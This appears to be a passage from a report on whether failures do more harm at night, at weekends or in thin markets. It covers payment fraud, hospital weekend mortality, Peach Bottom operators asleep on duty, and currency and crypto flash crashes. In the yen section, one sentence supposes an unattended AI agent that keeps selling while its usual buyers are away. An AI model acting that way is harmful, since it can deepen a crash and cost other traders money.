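Most payment fraud needs no access to a bank's systems. In business e-mail compromise, criminals take over or imitate an e-mail account and persuade an employee to send a payment to the wrong account. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints about it and losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. The total is 94 times what ransomware victims reported losing, although the ransomware figure leaves out most of the cost of downtime.

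An employee normally has to be at work to make the payment, so these thieves probably prefer the last hours before closing, and a count of night-time attacks would miss their attacks. The FBI's report can't be used to test this because it breaks complaints down by type of crime, age and state, but not by weekday or hour.

The FBI also runs a team that tries to get the money back. According to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, the team checks whether a case meets its criteria, then sends the details to a named contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze. In 2025, the team handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft and froze $679 million, a success rate of 58% (Security Point Break, 2026). It froze $1.3 million in one house-purchase fraud (Adams and Reese, *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*).

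A typical victim's chances are probably worse than 58%. The team handled far fewer incidents than there were complaints about business e-mail compromise alone, and victims who report quickly are more likely to have a case worth pursuing. The FBI asks people to file as fast as possible, but an average for all cases can't show how much each hour of delay reduces the share frozen. The FBI would have to publish that share for different delays between transfer and complaint.

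FinCEN, the financial-crime unit of the US Treasury, told banks in a 2016 advisory that stolen money had been easier to recover when victims reported the fraud within 24 hours. A company that pays a false invoice late on Friday and notices on Monday morning is too late to report it within that time. But many victims find out only when the real supplier asks for its money, perhaps weeks later, and in those cases the weekday of the payment hardly matters.

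### "Friday afternoon" fraud in British house purchases

British solicitors call one form of this crime "Friday afternoon" fraud. It targets conveyancing, the legal work of transferring a property, in which large sums pass through solicitors' accounts on a date fixed in advance. Criminals get into the e-mails between solicitor and client and change the bank details. The Law Society's *Solicitor fined for failing to spot Friday afternoon cyber fraud* describes a case in which a solicitor sent more than £290,000 to a hacker. The parties had set completion, the day the sale goes through, for four weeks after they exchanged contracts, so anyone reading the e-mails could have known well ahead when the money would move.

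The name "Friday afternoon fraud" has led to a false statistic. In 2016, the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Conveyancing theft reported as biggest cybercrime problem for law firms* stated that three quarters of the cybercrimes reported to the regulator over a year were "some form of" Friday afternoon fraud, with £7 million in client losses. New Law Journal's *Cybercrime risks heighten for conveyancing firms* (2016) and Solicitors Journal's *Conveyancers hit hardest by Friday afternoon fraudsters* misreported this as three quarters of cybercrime taking place on a Friday afternoon. The regulator had counted a type of fraud that can happen on any day of the week, as Which?'s *Friday afternoon fraud* points out.

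Even if more frauds do occur on Fridays, that would be weak evidence that thieves exploit the weekend, because New Law Journal also notes that house sales usually complete on Fridays. If, hypothetically, 60% of sales completed on a Friday, thieves who ignored the weekend would still commit about 60% of their frauds that day. Comparing frauds per completed sale on each weekday would correct for this. A better test would compare ordinary Thursdays with the Thursday before Easter, after which British offices close for four days. Without such figures, the claim is plausible but rests on anecdote.

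### Telephone toll fraud

Long before AI agents existed, thieves exploited unattended machines that could spend their owners' money. An office telephone exchange, for example, can place calls at any hour at the firm's expense. In toll fraud, criminals rent premium-rate numbers abroad and break into the exchange, often through a weak voicemail password. They then make it dial those numbers and collect a share of the charges.

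In October 2014, Nicole Perlroth reported in The New York Times that thieves had run up $166,000 in calls over one weekend that March from a small architecture firm in Georgia to numbers in Gambia, Somalia and the Maldives. The Communications Fraud Control Association, an industry body, estimated worldwide losses from this kind of fraud at $4.73 billion for 2013. Perlroth wrote that the thieves typically work at weekends, when nobody is there to notice, but the loss estimate is not broken down by day.

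The attackers may not have needed the weekend. Perlroth reported that attackers could push through as many as 220 minutes of calls every minute. At $1 a minute, the charges would reach $166,000 in under 13 hours, less than the 16 hours between closing and opening on a weekday. A slower attack would need the weekend, but might be less likely to set off a phone company's fraud alarms. Either way, the exchange allowed calls at 3 a.m. that the firm would never have made even during working hours. Blocking international and premium calls while the office is closed removes most of the danger and places little burden on most firms.

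### When settlement never closes

Instant payment systems settle transfers in seconds at any hour. The Federal Reserve has run one, FedNow, since July 2023, and since October 2025 banks in the euro area have had to offer customers euro transfers that arrive within ten seconds, day or night. Thieves no longer need to send money before the weekend begins or wait for a bank to open before moving it on. With instant payments, the $58.2 million that sat in Manila from Friday to Tuesday could have passed through a dozen accounts on Friday night.

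A theft in Brazil illustrates the change. In the early hours of Monday 30 June 2025, thieves used an employee's credentials at C&M Software, a company that connects smaller institutions to the instant payment system Pix. They took at least R$541 million (about $100 million) from one of its clients, according to São Paulo police. Striking on Friday evening would have given them the most time before the working week began, but a few hours were apparently enough.

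A confirmed cryptocurrency transfer on a public blockchain has no recall procedure at all. On Friday 21 February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, then the largest known cryptocurrency theft. The theft is time-stamped 2:13 p.m. UTC, or 6:13 p.m. in Dubai, so most studies would record it as an off-hours attack.

Calling the Bybit theft an off-hours attack would be misleading, because it needed staff at work and their schedule set its timing. Sygnia, a security company that investigated for Bybit, found that the hackers had altered the website of Bybit's wallet provider two days before the theft. Their code waited for Bybit to make a transfer of its own, then changed the transaction that its staff were approving. Once the staff had signed, even an attentive night shift could have done little. By late April, Bybit's chief executive reported that less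 than 4% of the money had been frozen. The figure was 58% in the cases that the US recovery team handled, but the samples differ too much for a fair comparison.

### Rules that let banks wait

If nobody can recall a payment, it can only be stopped before it leaves. Since 30 October 2024, British law has let banks delay a domestic payment until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Previously, they had to deliver it by the end of the next business day. Weekends don't count toward the limit, so a bank can hold a suspicious payment ordered on a Friday until the following Thursday, which gives investigators two extra days.

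The delay helps only if software flags the payment within seconds, before it goes out, and staff can examine it when they return. Holding the payment is a fail-safe default, but a wrongly flagged house purchase may fall through during the delay.

In October 2021, after robbers had forced victims to empty their accounts through Pix, Brazil's central bank set a default cap of R$1,000, then under $200, on transfers between individuals from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m., whether or not they look suspicious. Customers can ask for a higher limit, but their bank must wait at least 24 hours before granting it, so a robber can't have the cap raised on the spot. The C&M thieves avoided such protections by attacking the institutions' own accounts, which had no personal cap.

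## Hospital errors and deaths at night and at weekends

Patients don't choose when an artery bursts or their heart stops, so hospital records can show whether the same emergency does more harm when fewer staff are on duty. The best-known finding is the weekend effect, in which patients admitted on a Saturday or Sunday are more likely to die than those admitted on a weekday. *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions* (Bion, Aldridge and colleagues, 2020) cites the same group's pooled analysis of 68 studies and 640 million admissions, in which the excess risk was 16%.

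Few researchers doubt that patients admitted at weekends are more likely to die, but they disagree about why. Hospitals may give worse care at weekends, when they have fewer senior doctors and slower access to scans, or the patients may be sicker when they arrive. Only worse care would be a reason to put more staff on duty.

### What the large studies found

Bell and Redelmeier (2001), in *Mortality among patients admitted to hospitals on weekends as compared with weekdays*, examined 3.8 million emergency admissions in Ontario between 1988 and 1997. They picked three conditions in which a short delay in treatment can be fatal. Among patients with a ruptured aneurysm of the abdominal aorta, the body's main artery, 42% of those admitted at weekends died in hospital, compared with 36% of those admitted on weekdays. For a blood clot in the lungs, the figures were 13% and 11%. For acute epiglottitis,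 a swelling that can block the windpipe, they were 1.7% and 0.3%.

The two researchers also checked the 100 conditions that caused the most deaths. The death rate was significantly higher at weekends for 23 of them and significantly lower for none. Chance alone would produce two or three in each direction. The aneurysm result is hard to explain by weekend patients being sicker, because someone with a ruptured aorta can't wait until Monday to go to hospital.

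Freemantle, Ray and colleagues (2015), in *Increased mortality associated with weekend hospital admission*, analysed 14.8 million admissions to English public hospitals in 2013–14, adjusting for age, diagnosis, other illnesses and other factors. Compared with a Wednesday admission, the risk of dying within 30 days was 2% higher for a Friday admission, 10% higher for Saturday, 15% higher for Sunday and 5% higher for Monday. These differences came to about 11,000 deaths a year, or 4% of all deaths within 30 days of admission.

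Another result in the same paper doesn't fit the staffing explanation well. Patients who were already in hospital were no more likely to die at a weekend, and their risk on a Saturday was 2% lower than on a Wednesday. If thin staffing causes deaths, some of them should be among patients already on the wards. The comparison is imperfect because hospitals do fewer major operations at weekends, and new arrivals need more decisions from senior doctors than patients already being treated.

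### The British dispute over seven-day services

On 16 July 2015, the British health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told BBC radio that the National Health Service (NHS) had "about 6000 avoidable deaths every year" and blamed them partly on a lack of consultants, the most senior hospital doctors, at weekends. In *Is the UK government right that seven day working in hospitals*, McKee describes using freedom of information requests to find the source of the claim. The health department replied in August with *Higher risk of death associated with weekend hospitalisation* (2015), which takes its figures from a 2012 paper by Freemantle's group. The 2012 paper found higher death rates after weekend admission but did not show that better staffing would have prevented any of the deaths.

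The NHS's medical director for England co-wrote the 2015 update, which appeared that September. It stated that to assume the deaths were avoidable "would be rash and misleading". In October, the government's summary of the evidence, *Research into 'the weekend effect' on patient outcomes and mortality* (2015), acknowledged that the number of avoidable deaths was unclear, but stated that hospitals should still act where there were good clinical reasons.

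Acting on incomplete evidence makes sense if the remedy is cheap, but seven-day services were not. *Weekend specialist intensity and admission mortality in acute hospital trusts in England* (Aldridge, Bion and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate of £1.07–1.43 billion. McKee cites a calculation that, even if the services prevented all 6,000 deaths, each year of healthy life gained would cost 1.5 to 2.4 times the usual NHS limit. Moving specialists to Sunday would also leave fewer of them on another day.

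### Fewer and sicker admissions

A weekend effect can appear even when no extra patients die. Suppose 100 emergency patients arrive on a Wednesday, the hospital admits them all, and four die. On Saturday, 100 similar patients arrive, but the doctors send home the nine with the mildest illness, who all recover. Four of the remaining 91 die. The death rate among admitted patients has risen from 4% to 4.4%, a 10% increase, which is as large as the Saturday effect in Freemantle's data. Adjusting for age and diagnosis wouldn't remove this increase if the doctors decided whom to admit by how ill each patient looked.

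In *Higher mortality rates amongst emergency patients admitted to hospital at weekends* (2016), Meacock, Anselmi and colleagues tested this by counting everyone who came to an accident and emergency (A&E) department, including those whom doctors sent home. Their data covered all 140 general hospital trusts (the NHS bodies that run hospitals) in England for 11 months from April 2013.

| Average per day | Weekday | Weekend day |
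|---|---|---|
| Visits to A&E | 37,812 | 38,254 |
| Deaths within 30 days of a visit | 388 | 378 |
| Admissions through A&E | 11,360 | 10,526 |
| Death rate after admission through A&E | 3.42% | 3.59% |
| Direct admissions, mostly from family doctors | 3,404 | 1,317 |
| Deaths after direct admission | 81 | 36 |
| Death rate after direct admission | 2.37% | 2.72% |

People who came to A&E at a weekend were about as likely to die as those who came on a weekday. The weekend death rate was higher, by 5%, only among patients who were admitted. The 7% drop in admissions at weekends would be enough to produce this excess, since leaving out that many patients with no risk of dying would raise the death rate by almost 8%. Among direct admissions, deaths fell by more than half at weekends, but the number of patients fell even further, so the death rate rose.

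Meacock told Medical Xpress (2016) that the weekend effect "is a statistical artefact", but the paper attributes it only partly to selection. After adjustment, the risk of death was 0.04 percentage points higher for people who came to A&E on a Sunday than for those who came on a Wednesday, but the excess was almost as large on Mondays.

If weekend patients are sicker, their blood test results should be worse. In *Mortality risks associated with emergency admissions during weekends and public holidays*, Walker, Mason and colleagues (2017) studied 503,938 emergency admissions to four Oxford hospitals over nine years. They first adjusted for the usual factors, such as age and diagnosis, then added the results of 15 routine blood tests. The test results explained 33% of the excess deaths for Saturday admissions, 52% for Sundays and 87% for public holidays. The remaining excess was 7% for Saturdays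 and 5% for Sundays.

These percentages are rough. The Saturday figure could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 70%, and only 54% of admissions had all 15 results. Some tests took place up to two days after admission, so a bad result could reflect poor hospital care as well as illness on arrival.

Walker and colleagues had no staffing records, so they tested for understaffing indirectly. Hospitals fix their rotas in advance, so when a Sunday is busier than usual, each doctor has more patients. Patients admitted on these busier days were no more likely to die. Most of the remaining excess deaths were among people admitted between 11 a.m. and 3 p.m. A staff shortage would not easily explain this, because hospitals usually have fewer senior doctors at night.

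Records from other hospitals also suggest that weekend patients are sicker. Mohammed, Faisal and Richardson (2017), in *Impact of the level of sickness on higher mortality*, compared 47,117 emergency admissions using scores based on vital signs such as pulse and breathing, where a higher score means a sicker patient. The average score was 2.53 at weekends and 2.30 on weekdays. *Reduced 30-day in-hospital but increased long-term mortality* used two decades of records from a Dublin hospital and found that weekend patients were less likely than weekday patients to die in hospital within 30 days, but more likely to die in the long run. Frailer patients would explain the long-run result better than worse weekend care would.

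*Linking the severity of illness and the weekend effect*, however, found higher death rates after admission on weekend evenings even after adjusting for other illnesses and for how urgent emergency staff judged each case to be. *Impact of out-of-hours admission on patient mortality* also found higher death rates after night admissions, with the highest risk on weekend nights. So sicker patients explain much of the weekend effect, but worse care could explain the rest.

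### Specialist hours and clinical errors

In the first phase of the High-intensity Specialist-Led Acute Care (HiSLAC) project, Aldridge and colleagues asked specialists at 115 English hospital trusts how many hours they had spent with emergency patients on one Sunday and one Wednesday in June 2014. In the typical trust, specialists spent 48% as many hours per emergency admission on the Sunday as on the Wednesday.

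If missing specialists caused the weekend effect, it should have been largest in the trusts where specialist time fell most. The correlation between the two was −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. But only 45% of the specialists replied, and in 90% of the trusts specialist time on Sunday was below 70% of Wednesday's, so the comparison can't show what full weekday cover on a Sunday would achieve.

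For the later phase, Bion and colleagues had 79 doctors review the case records of 4,000 emergency patients at 20 trusts, half of them admitted at weekends. The doctors found 0.41 errors per patient in both the weekend and weekday groups. After adjustment, the weekend rate was 4% lower (uncertainty range: 14% lower to 7% higher). Medication errors were 8% less common for weekend admissions, a difference that could also easily be due to chance. Between 2012–13 and 2016–17, while the NHS was introducing its seven-day standards, errors became less frequent on weekdays as well as weekends.

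More of the weekend patients came by emergency ambulance (52%, against 42% on weekdays), fewer had a referral from a family doctor (8% against 20%), and more were already receiving end-of-life care or, in the reviewers' view, should have been.

This is the most direct evidence against worse weekend care, but it has two weaknesses. Two reviewers who read the same record hardly agreed on how many errors it contained, and such random disagreement tends to hide real differences. The study also sorted patients by day of admission but covered up to a week of their care, so someone who came in on a Sunday evening and stayed until Wednesday counted as a weekend admission despite getting most of their treatment on weekdays.

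For the same reason, the study can't show whether staff make more medication errors at 3 a.m. than at 3 p.m. That comparison would require the number of errors per dose at each hour, because nurses give far fewer drugs in the middle of the night. Voluntary error reports would add another bias, since a night nurse with no colleague nearby may be the only person who could notice the mistake.

One type of error, mistakes in resuscitation, was 2.6 times as frequent for weekend admissions, but there were only 38 such mistakes in 4,763 reviews. With nine categories of error, there is more than a one-in-three chance that at least one would show a significant difference by luck. Still, there is other evidence that resuscitation goes worse off-hours.

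### Cardiac arrests at night

*Survival From In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Nights and Weekends* (Peberdy et al., 2008) used a registry of 86,748 cardiac arrests among adults in 507 American hospitals. Arrests were about as frequent per hour at night (11 p.m. to 7 a.m.) as during the rest of the day (rate ratio 0.96), but 14.7% of the night patients survived to leave hospital, compared with 19.8% of the others.

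All these patients were already at the hospital when their hearts stopped, so decisions about admission explain the gap in survival less easily than they explain the weekend effect. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, hospitals and arrests. At night, more patients had no electrical activity in the heart when staff reached them, a state from which few recover. Some may have lain undiscovered for longer. If so, the response gap led to deaths before any doctor could make a mistake. Others may have had a worse kind of arrest.

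During the day and evening, survival was 20.6% on weekdays and 17.4% at weekends. At night, it was nearly the same on weekdays and at weekends. This pattern fits a shortage of staff, since staffing probably differs less between Tuesday and Saturday nights than between Tuesday and Saturday afternoons. Of all the hospital evidence, these figures most strongly support the claim that the same event does more harm off-hours.

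### Surgery just before a weekend

Studying planned operations also helps avoid bias from differences in which patients arrive at different times, because hospitals set most of the dates in advance. A patient who has surgery on a Friday recovers over the weekend, when fewer staff are there to notice a complication.

*Postoperative Outcomes Following Preweekend Surgery* (Ranganathan, Riveros and colleagues, 2025) compared 429,691 adults in Ontario who had one of 25 common operations either on the last working day before a weekend or on the first one after it. Within 30 days, 8.49% of the pre-weekend group had died, had a complication or gone back into hospital, compared with 8.13% of the post-weekend group, a difference of about one patient in 280. Deaths were rare in both groups, at 0.16% and 0.15%.

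With so many patients, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may have causes other than weekend care. Surgeons who operated before the weekend had a median of 14 years in practice, compared with 17 for those who operated after it, and the difference in outcomes shrank when the researchers adjusted for the doctors' characteristics. The effect was scarcely larger for patients who spent at least 48 hours in hospital after surgery (6% higher odds of a bad outcome, against 5% overall), although they were the most exposed to weekend care. The researchers also lacked clinical data on how ill each patient was just before the operation. An earlier Ontario study by Dubois and colleagues, which covered only planned operations with a hospital stay of at least two days, found no difference in deaths between Friday and Monday operations.

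Urgent operations at first showed the opposite pattern, with better results before the weekend. This seems to be because some patients who arrived on a Friday or Saturday had to wait until Monday for surgery and were sicker by then. When the researchers excluded these delayed cases, the pre-weekend group again did slightly worse. The delay may itself have been a harm of the weekend, but in the main comparison it worsened Monday's results.

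### A randomised trial of night specialists

The best way to test whether extra night staff help is to add them on randomly chosen nights and compare the results with other nights. Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013) did this for a year in a 24-bed unit at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania and reported it in *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*.

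Each week, the unit was randomly assigned one of two staffing arrangements for 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In half the weeks, an intensivist (a senior doctor who specialises in intensive care) stayed on the unit all night and examined every new patient. In the other weeks, the daytime intensivists went home but remained available by telephone. Under both arrangements, three residents (qualified doctors still in specialist training) worked every night and had to discuss each new admission and critical event with a more senior doctor within an hour.

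The trial included 1,598 patients, 61% of whom arrived at night. The main measure was how soon patients could leave the unit. The rate of discharge with a night intensivist was 0.98 times the rate without one, so there was no sign of faster recovery. Of the patients who had an intensivist present on their first night, 19% died in the unit, compared with 18% of those who did not. The researchers also found no significant benefit for the sickest patients, those admitted at night, or those treated when the residents were newest to the job.

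Most residents who answered a survey thought the night intensivists improved care. Fewer than half of the residents replied, and the questions had a positive slant, but the contrast with the patients' results is a reason not to judge night cover by whether staff find it reassuring.

A small benefit remains possible. The trial's margin of uncertainty for deaths in the unit runs from 10% fewer to 28% more, and a 10% reduction would have saved about 18 lives per 1,000 patients. Kerlin and colleagues suggest that a unit staffed by specialists all day may have little left to improve at night, or that handing patients to a different doctor each evening may offset some of the benefit.

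The trial also compared two kinds of night coverage. In the weeks without a night intensivist, resident doctors were at the bedside and had a duty to call, within an hour, a doctor at home who already knew the patients. The doctors at home received a median of two calls a night. Having this expert at the bedside instead of on the telephone made no measurable difference, but the trial didn't test what would happen if the residents had nobody to call, or if the unit had no residents.

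Observational studies suggest that the benefit of having an intensivist at night depends on daytime staffing. Kerlin and colleagues cite a comparison of 49 American intensive care units by Wallace and colleagues. Having an intensivist at night was associated with lower death rates in the 22 units where intensivists did not routinely look after patients by day, but not in the 27 with strong daytime cover. A 2017 review for the American Thoracic Society, which Kerlin also led, found no overall link between night intensivists and deaths.

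Which staff a hospital adds may also matter. McKee describes a study of 103 English stroke units in which patients did no better where consultants made rounds seven days a week, but death rates were lower where more registered nurses worked at weekends. Nurses spend far more time at the bedside than consultants, so they may be the first to notice a patient getting worse. However, the units weren't assigned their staffing at random, and those with more nurses may have been better in other ways.

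### Fatigue on the night shift

Full staffing at night doesn't remove the effects of tiredness. In *Shift work, safety and productivity*, Folkard and Tucker (2003) pooled studies of industrial accidents and injuries where the work seemed comparable across shifts. Compared with morning shifts, the risk was 18% higher on afternoon shifts and 30% higher on night shifts. It also rose over consecutive night shifts, and was 36% higher on the fourth night than on the first.

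Within the night shift, accident risk was highest in the first few hours and then fell, with only a small rise between 3 and 4 a.m., when people tend to be sleepiest. Risk may fall because workers do less work, or less dangerous work, towards morning. Someone who only watches a screen, such as a person overseeing AI agents, would not get this lighter workload, because they have to keep watching all night.

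*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan et al., 2004) describes a trial that randomly assigned first-year doctors in Boston either to the traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more every third night, or to one with shifts of no more than about 16 hours. Observers followed the doctors, who made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the shorter one. The trial tested long shifts and long weeks, so it doesn't show how a rested doctor performs at night.

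Landrigan and colleagues tried a similar change in six children's intensive care units, with the opposite result. Their 2020 trial, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident-Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, found 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the shorter schedule and 79 on the traditional one. Each doctor looked after 8.8 patients on the shorter schedule, compared with 6.7 on the traditional one. After the researchers adjusted for this difference, the shorter schedule was no longer associated with more errors. Shorter shifts probably do reduce mistakes from fatigue, but a hospital that introduces them without hiring more doctors can lose that benefit because its doctors are overworked.

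### Peach Bottom

Licensed operators staffed the control room of the Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania around the clock, but some slept on duty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a report of this on 24 March 1987 and a week later ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), control room staff had slept or neglected their duties from time to time for at least five months, particularly on the 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift.

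Supervisors didn't solve the problem, because some of them were asleep too. An NRC official testified that a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators had once dozed at the same time (Los Angeles Times, *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) reports that at other times operators left the control room area unattended. The NRC found that managers, including shift superintendents and those above them, either knew about this and tolerated it or should have known.

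Fatigue was probably only part of the cause. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) describes horseplay as well as sleeping, and reports that the company's remedies included a new shift rotation and less comfortable chairs. The rotation might reduce tiredness, but the chairs would only make it harder to fall asleep. The NRC let the plant restart two years after a shutdown that followed misconduct by 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

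A staffing survey would have recorded Peach Bottom as fully covered on every one of those nights, because the rota showed only who was in the room. A reactor that runs normally gives its operators little to do for hours at a time, so they could sleep without affecting the plant's output. Only someone who checked on them, or an alarm that needed an answer, could have revealed whether they were awake.

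## Flash crashes in thin markets

In a thin market, a mistaken sale can do its damage before anyone could intervene, so the harm depends more on how many buyers are already waiting than on how quickly someone responds. This differs from medical care, where patients may do worse at night because help comes late.

### How one order moves a price

Most electronic markets keep an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. A trader who wants to sell immediately trades with the highest offer to buy first, then the next highest, until the order is filled. Liquidity is the ease of trading a given amount without moving the price much, and it depends on how many orders are waiting near the current price.

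Suppose someone sells 10,000 shares at once when the price is $100. In the deep order book below, buyers have bid for all 10,000 shares within 50 cents of that price. In the thin book, the nearest bid is a dollar away and the rest are lower.

| Shares sold so far | Price in the deep book | Price in the thin book |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $99.90 | $99 |
| 4,000 | $99.80 | $98 |
| 6,000 | $99.70 | $96 |
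| 8,000 | $99.60 | $94 |
| 10,000 | $99.50 | $92 |

The same order moves the price by 0.5% in the deep book and 8% in the thin one. Compared with selling everything at $100, the seller loses $3,000 in the deep book and $42,000 in the thin one.

The price may then fall further, because many investors leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level. A stop-loss at $95 isn't triggered in the deep book, but in the thin book it adds another sale just as the bids are running out, and that sale may trigger stop-losses at lower prices. A flash crash is a very fast, unusually large price move that news can't fully explain and that mostly reverses soon afterwards.

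Direct evidence shows that real order books thin out at certain hours. *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), a review for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, tracked the cost of selling £5 million for dollars at each hour over four ordinary days. Liquidity was best when London and New York were trading and fell outside those hours, particularly early in the Asian morning. This is cleaner evidence than any single disaster because the order size was fixed and nobody picked the days for having a crash. BIS left the scale off its charts for confidentiality, so they don't show how much more a night-time sale costs.

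### Sterling just after midnight

The crash BIS reviewed began at 12:07 a.m. in London, or 8:07 a.m. in Tokyo. The pound fell from $1.26 to $1.2494 in about eight seconds. This first drop was orderly, with £252 million changing hands on one of the main platforms and little change in the gap between buying and selling prices. Thirty seconds later, the pound traded at $1.1491, almost 9% below its starting price. By then, sellers had used up every standing bid on several platforms. The worst disruption lasted less than ten minutes, and by 12:20 a.m. the pound had settled 2.2% below where it began.

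BIS found no single trigger. Early commentary blamed a Financial Times article about France's demands in the Brexit talks, but the article appeared ten seconds after the fall began and repeated remarks that other outlets had already reported. BIS couldn't rule out a mistyped order or deliberate manipulation, but found little hard evidence for either.

Automatic selling probably made the fall much worse. Banks that deal in currency options often have to hedge their risk by selling more pounds as the pound falls, and some do this automatically, regardless of how many buyers are left. BIS estimated that this hedging, together with stop-losses and similar client orders, could have required up to £3.5 billion of sales during the fall. The two platforms it studied handled just over £2 billion in the ten minutes around the crash. Not all of the potential selling took place, but BIS considered the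 amount sizeable even for London trading hours, so the time of day can't fully explain the crash.

Buyers were also leaving the market. Many dealers use programs that quote prices continuously and stop when prices move too far or their data looks wrong. During the crash, these halts lasted between two and 30 minutes. Some programs restarted by themselves, but many needed a manager's approval. *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, concludes that dealers' withdrawal amplified the fall. Pausing is a sensible fail-safe default for one firm, but when many firms pause together, they remove the liquidity that others rely on.

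Staff were on duty, but market participants told BIS that at some firms, those working outside London hours had less experience of trading sterling, lower risk limits and less knowledge of which algorithms suited the conditions. BIS concluded that the market would probably have coped better with the early selling if it had come during the main trading day. The hourly liquidity figures support that judgement.

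### The yen on a Japanese holiday

Bloomberg's *Witching Hour for Currencies Strikes Again as Yen Breaks Loose* describes the period between the New York close and the Tokyo open as notorious among currency traders. It cites a consultancy's 2016 estimate that trading volume drops to 2% of its peak during this period.

On 3 January 2019, the yen rose 3% against the US dollar in about 30 seconds during this gap. It was 7:36 a.m. in Tokyo and 5:36 p.m. on 2 January in New York. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Recent Japanese Yen Flash Event* (2019) describes how the shock spread to the Australian dollar, which fell 3% against the US dollar within about two minutes and ended up around 7% lower against the yen. Both currencies reversed about half their moves against the US dollar within a few minutes, and more over the next hour.

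Investors were already nervous because Apple had cut its revenue forecast, but trading had been orderly, and no important news came out when the yen jumped. The Reserve Bank of Australia suspects that automatic orders contributed. Many individual Japanese investors had bet on higher-yielding currencies against the yen. When such bets lose too much, brokers' software automatically closes them by buying yen, which pushes it up further. Some dealers' programs may also have switched themselves off.

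Liquidity was low because Auckland and Sydney were the only currency centres open, many traders were still away after New Year, and Japanese banks were closed for a public holiday. The stop-losses kept running through the holiday while dealers who would normally have traded against them were away. An unattended AI agent could cause the same problem if it kept selling while its usual buyers were off work.

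Bloomberg lists falls in the South African rand in January 2016 and the pound that October as earlier cases in the same gap, and the Reserve Bank of Australia also records several. That seems like a lot for a period of two or three hours a day, and it fits the idea that thin markets are more fragile. But "flash crash" has no agreed definition, and analysts who expect trouble during those hours may be more likely to count events that happen then.

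### Cryptocurrencies on a Friday evening

Cryptocurrencies trade every day of the week, including days when many traders are off. On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports, and cryptocurrency prices collapsed. *$3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds*, by the market data company Amberdata, dates the start of the cascade to 4:50 p.m. in New York, when the US stock market had just closed for the weekend. It was 9:50 p.m. in London and early Saturday morning in Singapore.

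*TRV Risk Monitor No. 1, 2026* (2026), from the European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, reports that Bitcoin fell more than 12% and Ether more than 15% within hours. Some smaller coins lost 40–60% before partly recovering.

Forced selling by software caused much of the damage. Traders can bet with borrowed money by leaving collateral with an exchange. If their losses use up too much of the collateral, the exchange automatically closes the bet, which is called a liquidation. Closing a bet on rising prices means selling, which lowers the price and can trigger the next liquidation. Amberdata counts $6.93 billion of liquidations in 40 minutes, including $3.2 billion in a single minute. All these figures are rough. Amberdata's total up to 3 a.m. UTC is $9.89 billion, while ESMA cites a total of $19 billion and thinks even this is probably too low.

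If there are too few buyers for a liquidated position, some exchanges also close winning traders' positions by force. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts these closures at about $2 billion that day on the exchange Hyperliquid and describes a five-minute burst of them.

Hyperliquid's order books were generally thin. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) measured them every five minutes from 9 October to 3 November 2025, across 184 contracts. The median book had only $420,000 of bids within 1% of the current price. The snapshots covered every hour of the day, so the prices of many smaller contracts were probably easy to move during the day as well as at night. But the period includes the crash and its aftermath, when books may have been thinner than usual.

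The cause of the crash is still disputed. ESMA's account includes an apparent attack on the way Binance, the largest exchange, valued collateral. The attackers sold certain tokens on Binance to drive down their price there. According to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025), Binance said the market hit its low at 21:20–21:21 UTC, while the severe falls in those tokens came after 21:36. If those times are right, the falls can't have caused the low. Binance has an interest in this version, but its trading records could confirm or refute it. In January 2026, its founder called the accusations "far-fetched" (Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations*).

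The Friday evening timing may have made the fall worse, because investors who wanted to reduce risk before the weekend had few other open markets to sell in. ESMA instead emphasises heavy borrowing, extreme volatility and technical failures at exchanges, which kept some users from closing their positions. To test whether the hour mattered, researchers would need to compare order book depth on ordinary Friday evenings with depth at midday.

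### A crash on a busy afternoon

Markets can also become thin in the middle of the working day. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. in New York on 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell a further 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. Many of the nearly 8,000 shares and funds traded that day made similar moves, according to the official summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

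CNNMoney (2010) reports the regulators' explanation that an investor used an algorithm to sell a large number of futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. High-frequency traders and other buyers absorbed the sales at first, but the algorithm sent more sell orders as trading volume rose.

High volume can be a poor guide to liquidity because it measures completed trades, not the bids still available to the next seller. In a panic, traders can pass the same contracts back and forth while the order book empties, so a program that sells faster when volume rises may speed up just as buyers disappear. The investor's sale was probably not the only cause of the crash, since it made up less than 9% of the contract's volume while it was under way.

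The 2010 fall was larger than the yen's move in 2019, although it happened at a much busier time. Markets are more fragile in quiet hours, but they can crash at busy times too.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

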